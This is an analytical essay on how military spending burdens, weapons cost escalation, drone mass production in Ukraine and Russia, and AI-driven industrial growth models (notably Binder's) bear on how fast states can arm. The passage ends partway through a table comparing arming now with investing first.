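The heavy burden evidently did not stop the Soviet Union from building an enormous arsenal, partly because citizens could not vote out a government that neglected their living standards. But cost may have slowed the buildup. CIA analysts later concluded that Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing in the mid-1970s, at about the time the economy slowed. By then the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear equality with the United States and signed its first agreements to limit missiles, which could also explain why purchases stopped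 growing.

Gorbachev wanted to free resources for civilian industry. In 1987 he accepted a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States did, and in 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. His predecessors had carried a similar military burden, but its cost restrained Gorbachev more because he cared more about what civilians were giving up.

Some writers argue that military spending broke the Soviet state. A simple calculation suggests that it cannot have been the whole cause. If military spending had fallen from 15 to 6 per cent of output, the share left for civilian uses would have risen from 85 to 94 per cent, a gain of about 11 per cent. This equals roughly five years of growth at 2 per cent a year, and would have left Soviet living standards far below American ones. The long-run gain could have been larger, because the military took many of the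 best engineers and much of the best equipment. But central planning also wasted resources in civilian industry, oil prices collapsed in 1986, and Gorbachev's reforms weakened the party's control over the republics. The state had survived heavy military spending for decades before these things happened together.

### How China armed without cutting consumption

China's economy grew quickly in the 1980s without a comparable military buildup. Its leaders ranked defence last among four areas for modernisation and announced in 1985 that they would cut the army by a million soldiers. They saw less danger of a major war and wanted to develop the economy first. Their views began to change in the 1990s, after the United States demonstrated its advanced weapons in the 1991 Gulf War and sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan during a crisis in 1996.

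Chinese military spending has risen for 31 consecutive years, the longest run for any country in SIPRI's records. The economy grew roughly tenfold over that time, and military spending generally stayed at about 2 per cent of GDP or less. Household consumption rose several times over. Its share of output fell in the 2000s, mainly because China invested more than 40 per cent of its GDP in factories, housing and infrastructure, so households gave up far more consumption for investment than for arms.

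SIPRI estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025. If spending had stayed at its 2016 level, it would have been about $130 billion lower. That difference is about 0.65 per cent of Chinese GDP, and the economy grew by roughly 60 per cent over the same nine years. In 2025, the military budget rose by about $23 billion. If GDP grew by 5 per cent, as official figures indicate, the military took about 2.5 per cent of the extra output. The American military took more than half of the extra output between 1950 and 1953.

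These calculations depend on how much China actually spends. The published defence budget for 2025 was about $250 billion. SIPRI's estimate is about a third higher because it includes items outside that budget, such as paramilitary police and some military research. The US Department of Defense said in 2024 that China spends 40 to 90 per cent more than it announces, which would put its military burden at about 1.8 to 2.4 per cent of GDP. Even the upper figure is below the American burden of 3.1 per cent.

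A much higher estimate, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, put Chinese military spending at about $711 billion in 2022. It adjusts for lower Chinese wages and prices, so it measures how much military power the money buys. The same adjustment would also make the Chinese economy larger, so the estimate does not mean that Chinese civilians gave up two or three times as much. If spending outside the published budget had grown much faster than the rest, that would be a more serious problem for the claim of a stable burden. Outsiders cannot reliably rule out such growth.

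Slower economic growth seems to have slowed China's military buildup, though not in 2025. In the 2000s, when the economy was growing by about 10 per cent a year, the official military budget often rose by more than 10 per cent. From 2016 to 2025, SIPRI's estimates imply that military spending grew by an average of 5.5 per cent a year in real terms. But it rose by 7.4 per cent in 2025, the largest increase of the decade. A campaign against corruption in military procurement removed several senior officials but does not appear to have held spending back.

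China could continue at this pace for a long time. If military spending grew by 7.4 per cent a year and the economy by 5 per cent, military spending would rise from 1.7 to 2.1 per cent of GDP in ten years. With economic growth of 3 per cent, it would reach 2.6 per cent, still a smaller share than the United States spends now. A moderate slowdown would not by itself force China to stop its buildup, though an ageing population will increase demand for pensions and health care.

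### How China's rivals responded

Between 2016 and 2025, according to SIPRI, Japan's military spending rose by 61 per cent, almost as much as China's 62 per cent. But Japan's economy hardly grew, so its military burden rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent of GDP, the highest since 1958. Taiwan's spending rose by 59 per cent and its burden from 1.8 to 2.1 per cent. In 2025 Taiwan's government set a goal of 5 per cent by 2030, after President Trump had called for 10 per cent.

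Japan responded late to China's buildup. It kept its military spending at around 1 per cent of GDP for decades, including many years in which China's spending was growing quickly. It launched its present buildup in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, and SIPRI attributes the plan to worries about both China and North Korea. Elsewhere in the region, Australia and Vietnam both increased their military spending between 2016 and 2025, but its share of GDP fell from 2.1 to 1.9 per cent in Australia and from 2.5 to 2.2 per cent in Vietnam.

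The United States still spends 2.8 times as much as China on defence, down from 3.2 times in 2024. In 2025 it allocated $13.9 billion to Virginia-class attack submarines and $9.9 billion to new nuclear-armed submarines, partly to deter China. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter quotes a SIPRI researcher who expects the recent fall in American spending to be short-lived, since Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. China's growth has thus allowed it to arm with little sacrifice by its own citizens, while some of its rivals have had to devote more of their output to defence or fall behind.

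### What limited arsenals besides cost

The table compares the cases with rough figures for civilians. "Civilian output" means everything except military spending.

| State and years | Military burden | Real military spending | Change for civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1950–53 | 5.0% to 13.2% | 3.2 times | Private purchases up about 8% |
| United States, 1953–87 | 13.2% to under 7% | 1.3 times | Private purchases more than doubled |
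| Soviet Union, 1980s | Probably 15% or more | Slow growth, then cuts | Consumption low and growing slowly |
| China, 2016–25 | 1.7% to 1.7% | 1.6 times | Civilian output up about 60% |
| Japan, 2016–25 | 0.9% to 1.4% | 1.6 times | Civilian output up slightly |

The largest increase, in the United States after 1950, followed an invasion, but a mistaken belief in a threat could also raise spending. In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" and raised military spending after he became president in 1961. According to Higgs's figures, spending rose 11 per cent between 1960 and 1962, but by 1965 it was below its 1957 level.

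American military spending also fell while the country grew richer. It dropped by 29 per cent between 1968 and 1976, to slightly less than before the Vietnam buildup. Much of the public had turned against the war, and later against military commitments more generally. In both Korea and Vietnam, support for the war fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold.

In the 1960s the United States stopped adding long-range land-based missiles because more of them would have achieved little. Pentagon analysts under the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads could kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of its industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise those figures to 39 and 77 per cent. McNamara judged that the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the population and destroy half of industry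 was enough to deter an attack. The government capped long-range land-based missiles at 1,054. The total American nuclear stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, five years before the first treaty limiting strategic weapons.

That number was far larger than McNamara's standard required, because planners wanted enough warheads to survive a first strike, and many of the weapons were for battlefields or for attacks on Soviet forces. How many were enough therefore depended on what the military wanted the weapons to do. The Soviet Union continued to build well beyond the American total.

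Arms control limited some weapons but often shifted competition to others. The 1972 agreements capped missile launchers and restricted each side to two missile defence sites. Both governments then fitted several warheads to each missile, so their strategic arsenals kept growing. Later treaties required both sides to destroy weapons and let inspectors check that they did. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today.

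China kept only a few hundred warheads for decades, including years when its economy grew by 10 per cent annually. It could have afforded today's larger arsenal long before it began to build it, but its leaders thought a small force was enough to deter an attack if it could survive one. In recent years they have expanded the force quickly, to at least 600 warheads by early 2025. Many analysts think American missile defences and precise conventional weapons made China's leaders doubt that a small force would survive.

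## The cost and pace of weapons production today

Gubrud expected automated production to make weapons extremely cheap. Manufacturers have been automating their factories for decades, but the prices of most major weapons have risen faster than inflation. Small drones are the main exception. Ukraine and Russia now make millions of them a year, though people still do much of the assembly.

### Why aircraft and ships keep getting more expensive

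In 1979 Norman Augustine, an American defence official, found that the price of a new fighter aircraft had risen about tenfold every twenty years since 1910. At that rate, the whole defence budget would buy only one aircraft in 2054. *Updating Augustine's Law*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, extends his figures to 2024 and finds that prices have kept rising. By 2016 an F-35 fighter cost $140 million on average, not counting research or maintenance. The air force secretary expected a crewed next-generation fighter to cost about $300 million.

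Augustine did not adjust for inflation, so his figures exaggerate the trend. In *Defence investment cost escalation*, Hove and Lillekvelland (2015) measured how much faster the cost of each type of weapon had risen than consumer prices. They then estimated how much of the rise remained after allowing for performance, such as speed and range, and for the number produced.

| Weapon | Annual rise in real unit cost | Cost after 30 years at that rate | Annual rise after allowing for performance and numbers |
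|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft | 7.0% | 7.6 times | 3.9% |
| Submarines | 4.5% | 3.7 times | 1.7% |
| Frigates | 2.4% | 2.0 times | 0.8% |
| Main battle tanks | 2.1% | 1.9 times | 1.1% |
| Small arms | 1.2% | 1.4 times | no estimate |

If a fighter's cost rises by 7 per cent a year and the budget for fighters by 2 per cent, an air force can buy only half as many after about 15 years. American purchases have fallen in this way. According to *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008), the Pentagon bought 193 fighters in 1975, when budgets were tight, but only 66 in 2005, when they were rising fast.

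Competition in quality is probably the main cause of the growth in weapons costs. A fighter is worth little if it loses to the enemy's fighter, whereas a washing machine is useful however good the neighbours' machine is. Economists call weapons "tournament" goods for this reason. *Defence Equipment Cost Inflation in Europe* (Davies, Bangert and Watson, 2015) reports that better performance explains all of the cost growth in most categories of equipment. The Norwegian estimates in the table suggest a smaller role, since performance and production numbers together account for 44 per cent of the rise for fighters and 67 per cent for frigates.

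Small production runs may explain some of the rest. When each ship costs more, a government orders fewer, so it spreads the cost of development over fewer ships and shipyards get less practice. Britain planned twelve Type 45 destroyers and bought six. But Erwin, a defence journalist, reports that researchers at RAND rejected smaller orders as the explanation for rising American aircraft prices. RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) points instead to demands for stealth and low weight, and to regulations that protect American industry, workers and the environment. Small orders probably add to price rises that begin for other reasons.

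At least for aircraft, labour explains less of the rise in price than one might expect. Erwin reports that labour costs rose only slightly faster than inflation, and that labour's share of the price fell as manufacturers outsourced more of the work. An aircraft maker that automated only its own assembly line might therefore save little. It would save more if its suppliers also automated, because the price of each part includes their workers' wages.

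Shipyards depend more heavily on scarce skills. American Affairs' *No Solvency, No Security*, an essay by an employee of the arms company Anduril, compares welding a nuclear submarine to craftwork. About half of new American shipbuilders leave within a year, and all nine of the navy's shipbuilding programmes are running late. Anduril sells weapons designed for mass production, so it gains if governments turn away from older production methods.

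Products can become more complex without becoming more expensive. CSIS cites a 2009 Pentagon study that found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously with almost no increase in cost. NASA's cost model predicted that developing the Falcon 9 rocket under ordinary government management would cost almost $4 billion, but SpaceX spent about $400 million. Some of the rise in weapon prices therefore comes from how governments buy, and governments could reduce that part without AI.

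### How an arms race can absorb productivity gains

Suppose automation halves the cost of building a fighter of a given quality, from $100 million to $50 million. A state could save the difference or buy twice as many aircraft. But if its rival uses the same methods to build a much better fighter for $100 million, the $50 million fighters may lose to it, and the state will have to buy better ones too. Both then spend as much as before, and neither has an advantage.

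The unit cost of a weapon rises when the performance a state needs grows faster than productivity. If better performance adds 10 per cent a year to a fighter's cost and better production methods save 3 per cent, the cost rises by about 7 per cent a year. AI could increase both numbers by helping engineers design better weapons and build them more cheaply. In the contest model, states respond to cheaper weapons by buying more for the same money, and in a race for quality they buy better ones, so taxpayers save nothing in either case.

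The US Air Force's plans for uncrewed aircraft show how weapons meant to be cheap can become expensive. An early programme aimed for $3 million per aircraft. About eight years later, the air force secretary expected its successor, an autonomous aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, to cost $25 million to $30 million. That is still about a tenth of the estimate for a crewed fighter, so automation may have saved a great deal. But CSIS warns that the air force could again pursue better performance regardless of cost.

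Russia's long-range attack drones have changed in a similar way during the war. Ukraine learned to shoot down more than 90 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes. Russia then sent faster, jet-powered ones, and Ukraine stops only about 55 per cent of those, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. Out of 100 drones launched, fewer than ten ordinary ones get through, compared with 45 jet-powered ones, so Russia would get more drones through for the same money even if the jet-powered version cost four times as much.

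Zelensky said that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Ukraine is already testing new interceptors against them. Cheap drones led to cheap defences, which gave Russia a reason to buy more expensive drones.

### What drones cost and how many countries make

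The most common drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers, usually into a target, using video from its camera. A simple one costs around $500. Interceptor drones that can bring down a Shahed attack drone cost less than $2,000, according to a Ukrainian foundation that buys them. An air defence missile can cost a million dollars.

At $500 each, nine million FPV drones would cost $4.5 billion, about 5 per cent of what Ukraine spent on its military in 2025. FPV drones have changed how both armies fight. Yehor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, says Russian infantry used to attack in groups of 30 to 50 and now attack in groups of two to four, because drones can catch almost anyone in the open.

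Most figures for drone output come from governments at war or from people asking for money, and they measure different things.

| Country | Drones | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 8–9 million | Firsov's estimate of FPV output in 2026 |
| Ukraine | 10 million a year | Zelensky's figure for all drones, July 2026 |
| Russia | About 4 million | FPV output in 2025, implied by Ukrainian military figures |
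| Russia | 7.3 million | Planned FPV output in 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| United States | 100,000 a year | Official estimate of capacity in 2025 |
| United States | Over 300,000 | Planned purchases under a $1 billion programme |
| China | Nearly 1 million | Reported order for one-way attack drones |
| China | 1 billion a year | Two writers' calculation of what its factories could make |

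Ukraine produced about 3,000 drones in early 2022, according to an analyst in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. In November 2026, Firsov estimated that it had produced 8–9 million FPV drones that year (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). This estimate excludes bombers, interceptors and fixed-wing drones, so it is compatible with the total of ten million in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries through the defence ministry's procurement agency have reached 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025. These are one agency's purchases, so national output may have grown more slowly.

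A Russian deputy defence minister also reports rapid growth, according to *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Long-range drones are harder to make than FPV drones, and far fewer are made. Leaked documents describe a carbon fibre plant that could provide material for 28,000 more Shahed-type drones a year by 2029, according to Vivdych's *Russia's secret drone math* (2026). That would be a rise of 78 per cent, which implies that Russia can make about 36,000 a year now. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day, or 110,000 a year, and wants to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

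The United States pays more per drone than Ukraine and buys far fewer. The Pentagon hopes to reduce the price of a one-way attack drone from $5,000 to about $2,300 over four rounds of purchases, according to Small Wars Journal's *War Department Asks Industry to Make More Than 300K Drones, Quickly, Cheaply* (2025). Under a pattern known as Wright's law, costs often fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. If they fell by 20 per cent per doubling, reaching the Pentagon's target would take about three and a half doublings, or eleven times the original output. Ukrainian factories have already doubled their total output many more times than that, while a fighter programme that delivers a few dozen aircraft a year does so very few times.

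### The claim that China could build a billion drones a year

The largest figure in the table, a billion armed drones a year, is an estimate of what Chinese factories might make. The *American Affairs* essay attributes it to "American analysts" and cites *Factories First* (2025), by Martin Feldmann, a manufacturing entrepreneur, and Gene Keselman, a lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote that China's civilian manufacturers could retool in less than a year to reach that output without slowing the rest of the economy. By their own calculation, this would take less than 1 per cent of China's assembly capacity and less than 5 per cent of its battery output.

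Feldmann and Keselman's figure of less than 5 per cent of Chinese battery output looks doubtful. For the United States, they estimate that a billion drones would need 0.25 terawatt-hours of batteries. For that to be less than 5 per cent of Chinese output, China would have to make more than 5 terawatt-hours a year, well above world production at the time. They may have assumed smaller drones for China. Their calculation also leaves out explosives, storage and drone operators.

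They used the claim to argue for a five-year American programme, costing $25 billion to $30 billion, that could produce one million drones in the first year, ten million in the third and 100 million in the fifth. Even if the government bought only the drones from those three years, the budget would cover at most $270 each, about an eighth of the price the Pentagon hopes to reach. Even so, China could clearly make far more drones than it does. DroneXL (2025) relays a report that China has ordered nearly a million, which would be a thousandth of its supposed potential.

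### How much of the work machines do

Drones are cheap more because of their simple designs and mass-produced civilian parts than because robots build them. An FPV drone has about ten main parts, while a car has about 30,000. One Ukrainian plant makes 10,000 drones a month, but a guest on ChinaTalk describes hundreds of employees at Ukrainian plants attaching motors and propellers to frames. Many army units then take the drones apart and rebuild them, because only the soldiers know which radio frequencies the enemy is jamming that week.

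Automating final assembly would not make these drones much cheaper. Suppose 300 people, each working 160 hours a month, assemble 10,000 drones a month. Each drone then takes 4.8 hours of work. At $5 an hour, assembly labour costs $24 per drone, or about 5 per cent of a $500 price. Machines could still help a country that is short of workers or wants to expand production faster than it can hire.

Component production is more automated. Feldmann and Keselman describe machine tools that can each make five million motor parts with almost no operator involvement. But much of that production is in China. RUSI, a British defence institute, puts China's share of the permanent magnets in drone motors at 90 to 98 per cent. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* reports that Russia and Ukraine also both depend on China for carbon fibre, battery cells and some specialised chips. A state with fully automated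 assembly lines would still have to stop production if its supplier cut off magnets.

Newer American arms makers are also simplifying their designs. Anduril says its Barracuda missile has half as many parts as competing missiles and takes half as long to build. The company uses AI in designing weapons, but its new $1 billion factory in Ohio will employ thousands of people.

### What else a military buildup needs

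In *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, Todd Harrison (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute names four foundations of a country's ability to expand its forces quickly: economic strength, workforce capacity, industrial capacity and political will. Any one of them can be the limiting factor, so he advises against combining them into a single score.

| Foundation | What Harrison would track | What AI and robotics could relieve |
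|---|---|---|
| Economic strength | Economic growth; military cost per service member; government spending, revenue, debt and yearly financing needs as shares of GDP; the extra interest a government pays over a risk-free rate; interest rates compared with growth | Most of these, if growth is fast and governments can tax it |
| Workforce capacity | Working-age population, recruitment standards, conscription and skills | Shortages of factory workers, and of soldiers if weapons need fewer people |
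| Industrial capacity | Raw materials and energy, stockpiles, production capacity, the time needed to increase it, and innovation | Slow design and production, but not shortages of minerals or energy |
| Political will | Opinion of threats, leaders and institutions; income inequality | Some of the sacrifice, but not disagreement over whether a threat is real |

The financial limit on military spending is high. Harrison estimates from past wars that a country can devote at most 35 to 45 per cent of GDP to its military. The United States reached 43 per cent in the Second World War and spends a far smaller share now. Equipment has usually been harder to obtain than soldiers. In the First World War, American industry supplied only 10 per cent of the artillery and tanks that American forces used, and 20 per cent of the aircraft.

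Harrison expects the worst delays in a modern buildup to come from specialised suppliers, scarce skills, software and critical materials, more than from final assembly. Several large arms companies may compete for a contract while relying on the same small firm for an essential part. If that firm can make only 100 parts a month, the country can build only 100 missiles a month, however many assembly robots it has. AI could help by writing and testing software, or by redesigning the part so that other factories can make it. It could do less about a shortage of rare earths, and its data centres would compete with arms factories for electricity.

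Uncrewed weapons do not necessarily reduce the number of personnel a military needs. Harrison notes that the US military's uncrewed aircraft need as many personnel as crewed ones, partly because commanders use them more often and for longer missions. Uncrewed aircraft keep pilots out of danger, but people still have to fly, repair and arm them. Only weapons that operate and maintain themselves would remove the need for these personnel.

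If such weapons arrived, one of Harrison's indicators would become misleading. He treats military cost per service member growing faster than the economy as a warning sign, because the country can then afford only a smaller force. But if a state replaced half its service members with machines, this cost could double while its forces grew stronger.

Automation could strengthen or weaken the political will for a buildup. People might accept a buildup more readily if it involved no conscription and few casualties. But automation could also increase inequality, which Harrison counts as a threat to social cohesion.

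### Is the bottleneck money or capacity?

Production capacity, more than money, is usually the immediate limit on how fast rich countries at peace can arm. Russia has been making about 4.5 million artillery shells a year, according to *American Affairs*, compared with a projected 1.3 million for the United States and Europe together, whose combined economy is many times larger. China builds warships 3.3 times as fast as the United States on a much smaller military budget. Some munitions that Taiwan ordered from the United States in 2015 did not arrive until the end of 2024. Lower household consumption in the United States would not have shortened these delays much.

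Production capacity also costs money, and a state has to pay for it in advance. Ukraine's largest FPV makers needed two to three years to reach full production. A major American weapon takes more than twelve years to go from development to deployment. Harrison points out that half-empty factories look wasteful in peacetime but let a country expand production quickly in war. After the Cold War, the Pentagon encouraged arms companies to merge to avoid paying for idle plants. Today's shortage of capacity exists partly because governments chose to spend money on other things.

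Ukraine is closer to the limit of what it can afford. Zelensky's goal of 20 million drones a year depends on foreign support, and Ukrainian officials say the country could make more than 30 million if its allies paid (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*). The officials have an obvious incentive to say this because they want the funding. Powers reports that in October 2026 Ukraine had not yet used 15.4 billion euros of the European Union defence support available by the end of the year, so a lack of money may not be the only limit on production.

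Better automation could therefore speed up rearmament in rich countries even if their economies grew no faster, because it would let them turn approved budgets into weapons sooner without asking voters for new sacrifices. Cost would become the limit again once factories could expand quickly. A billion drones a year at $500 each would cost $500 billion, one and a half times what China spends on its entire military. Buying them would raise China's military spending from 1.7 to about 4.2 per cent of GDP. To build that many without spending a larger share of GDP, China would need much cheaper drones or a much larger economy, and factories that could build more factories might provide both.

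## Projections of arms production in an automated economy

How quickly factories could multiply depends on how much they produce each year compared with what they cost to build. At present it also depends on the supply of workers to run them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast output could grow if machines could do that work instead. He assumes that AI can do any mental work a person can, and argues that such an AI could also control robots. He finds that physical output could then double roughly every year, even with no other new technology.

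### How Binder estimates the speed of growth

The estimate starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An entry might give the value of the electricity used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American war planners funded his tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. Binder uses the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns.

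Binder then replaces the workers with machines that the economy produces. He assumes a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Each industry also buys computing in proportion to the labour it used to employ.

The last step uses a method by the mathematician John von Neumann for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts all its output back into production. If *x* lists the output of every industry, the condition is

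*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *Ax* is the materials and services that production uses up, *Dx* is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the new equipment needed to expand at the rate *g*. With only one industry, the equation becomes *g* = (1 − *A* − *D*)/*K*. In an invented example, a factory costs $60 to build and makes $100 of goods a year. Of that, $50 goes on materials and services and $10 on replacing worn-out equipment. The remaining $40 pays for two-thirds of another factory, so output doubles in just over a year. The full tables give a similar doubling time.

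An ordinary economy grows far more slowly than an automated one because it cannot manufacture workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces equipment that has worn out.

In a more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder adds costs and delays one at a time. The figures below assume that plants run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with normal pauses for maintenance.

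| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Households consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The last row depends on how much people want to consume now rather than later. If they care about the future almost as much as the present, the best share to reinvest is about 1/η, where η is the contest model's measure of diminishing marginal utility. With η = 2, they would reinvest half. The result is less sensitive to the price of robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises from 11 to 18 months.

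These figures are based on the production methods of 2017, which firms designed for expensive human workers. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that factories drop offices and other things only people need, that average plants perform closer to the best ones, and that firms use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. He also allows older methods, since a 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery. With these changes, he projects that output would double in four to eight months.

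Construction time limits how much a higher rate of capital reproduction can raise growth. If capital reproduces itself at a rate *r* but takes τ years to build, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *r* · *e*^(−*g*τ). With a delay of six months, doubling *r* from 2 to 4 per year raises *g* only from 1.13 to 1.71 per year.

### From today's economy to an automated one

No existing economy could immediately grow this fast. Machinery is about 1 per cent of United States output but would be 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. He expects investors to compete for machines and construction workers, which would at first make physical goods more expensive and might even lead factories to hire more people. Weapons would probably become more expensive too, because they need much the same machinery, metals and electronics. Automation could therefore make it harder for states to afford arms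 during the first few years.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows this transition while holding household consumption at its present level. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to build. Without construction delays, energy output would double in 4.3 years at present working hours, or in 2.4 years if plants ran day and night. With realistic delays and some growth in consumption, he expects the first doubling to take four to five years and the second about half as long.

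Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output would not speed up the transition, because the industries that make machinery can expand only so fast. A state could use the remaining 30 per cent for restaurants or health care without slowing growth, but using it for tanks might slow growth, because tank production needs the same steel and machine tools as new factories.

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar estimate of the initial speed by simpler methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first of the three stages they describe, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching them through phone cameras and advising them as they work. Better guidance might double output per worker, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers who move to manual jobs might double the workforce. They estimate that these changes together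 could raise physical output about tenfold. A shipyard short of experienced welders could gain a great deal before it had any capable robots.

In the second stage, robots build robots. Each year, American manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much as their equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that AI management could cut this to a year or less, though they write that the first doublings might take a few years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. In the third stage, which Gubrud wrote about, tiny machines copy themselves. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

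They expect growth to accelerate between these stages, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years. A state six months behind would have about 70 per cent as many robots as the leader at the start, but only a quarter as many by the end.

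### Why growth could be much slower

Not all models of advanced AI predict such speeds. In the RAND study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) ran 1,000 simulations of the economy from 2025 to 2045. Growth averaged 5.8 per cent a year with self-replicating AI agents (the median was 4.6), 2.0 per cent with AI tools and 1.8 per cent with neither. At 5.8 per cent, a country that spent a constant share of GDP on its military would triple its military spending in 20 years. That would be a large buildup, but closer to China's than to the one Gubrud feared.

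Much of the gap between these results and Binder's comes from different assumptions about investment. Sytsma assumed that the economy saves 20 to 30 per cent of its output and spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent on computing, whereas Binder's maximum requires it to reinvest everything. The number of AI workers a given amount of computing can support also varied a thousandfold between simulations and had the largest effect on the results. In a few simulations, output in 2045 was several orders of magnitude higher with agents than with tools.

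The US Congressional Budget Office's projections are lower still, implying growth of about 1.8 per cent a year until 2045. The economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will add about 1 per cent to American GDP over a decade. Binder replies that such forecasts implicitly assume that full automation will not happen. He accepts that this may be right, but considers it a prediction about technology rather than economics. His own result likewise depends on assuming that full automation will happen. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

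Some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time, but Binder argues that if machines did 19 tasks in 20 and people did the rest, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. The calculation assumes that nearly everyone can learn the tasks left to people, which may be unrealistic if these include designing warheads or commanding ships.

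Energy is a more serious limit than minerals. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, and Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. But building enough factories and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. If the economy ran on electricity instead, output would double in about 17 months with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and batteries. The solar estimate assumes four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was too little when a reader challenged it in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

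Another reader thought advanced computer chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted this, because chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he had not studied the question in detail. Even if the world supply of chips grew fast enough, a state could depend on a rival for them, as drone makers now depend on China for magnets.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) disputes the theory behind earlier forecasts of this kind. In the simplest models, output rises in proportion to capital, so growth never slows. But if returns to capital diminish even slightly, growth eventually falls to an ordinary rate. The essay also argues that research gets harder as knowledge accumulates, and that production cannot outpace what people want to consume. It questions whether annual growth of 30 per cent could last.

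In Binder's calculation, the economy grows by copying existing factories, so growth does not depend on research. The calculation does require the thousandth copy to be about as productive as the first. He tests this assumption for mining and finds a modest drop in productivity for metals and a larger one for fossil fuels.

The argument that limited consumer demand would limit growth is weakest for arms. Households may have enough cars, but a government that fears its rival can always use more weapons. One reply in the comments on Binder's series makes this point and adds that there is no limit to how expensive an arms race can get. Military demand could therefore keep an automated economy growing after consumers stopped wanting more goods.

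Governments could also forbid or slow automation. Binder thinks they would find it hard to stop automation entirely, because a country that allowed it would be vastly richer than its neighbours within a few years, and at least one would choose to do so. He discusses why competition would make restraint unstable in a podcast with Forethought. Competition could also lead states to allow automation out of fear, even if their citizens opposed it.

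### Arming now or investing first

In an economy whose output can double every year, a state that builds a weapon mainly gives up future growth. If the state reinvests everything for five years, its output rises to 32 times the original level. If it reinvests half, output doubles every 20 months, according to Binder, and reaches eight times the original level over the same period. At a real return of 5 per cent, roughly today's interest rate, $1 million grows to about $1.3 million in five years. In the automated economy, it would grow to $32 million.

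These multiples apply only after the transition. In Binder's model, energy output takes nearly five years to reach eight times today's level, even without construction delays.

If output grew this fast, maintaining present living standards would hardly limit arming. If households consumed 80 per cent of the original output, the same consumption would take up only 2.5 per cent of output once it had grown 32-fold. But if a state diverted 5 per cent of output from investment to arms every year, a military burden that looks modest today, its economy would be 12 per cent smaller after five years than it could have been, and 22 per cent smaller after ten. It could avoid this loss by taking the 5 per cent from household consumption instead, but that would bring back the ordinary guns-versus-butter trade-off.

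In this example, a state's factories make one unit of output a year. Each unit can be either a unit of weapons or enough new factories to make another unit every year. The table leaves out consumption and shows the total number of weapons built by the end of each year.

| End of year | Arm at once | Split output evenly | Invest for four years, then arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 0 |
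| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.1 | 0 |
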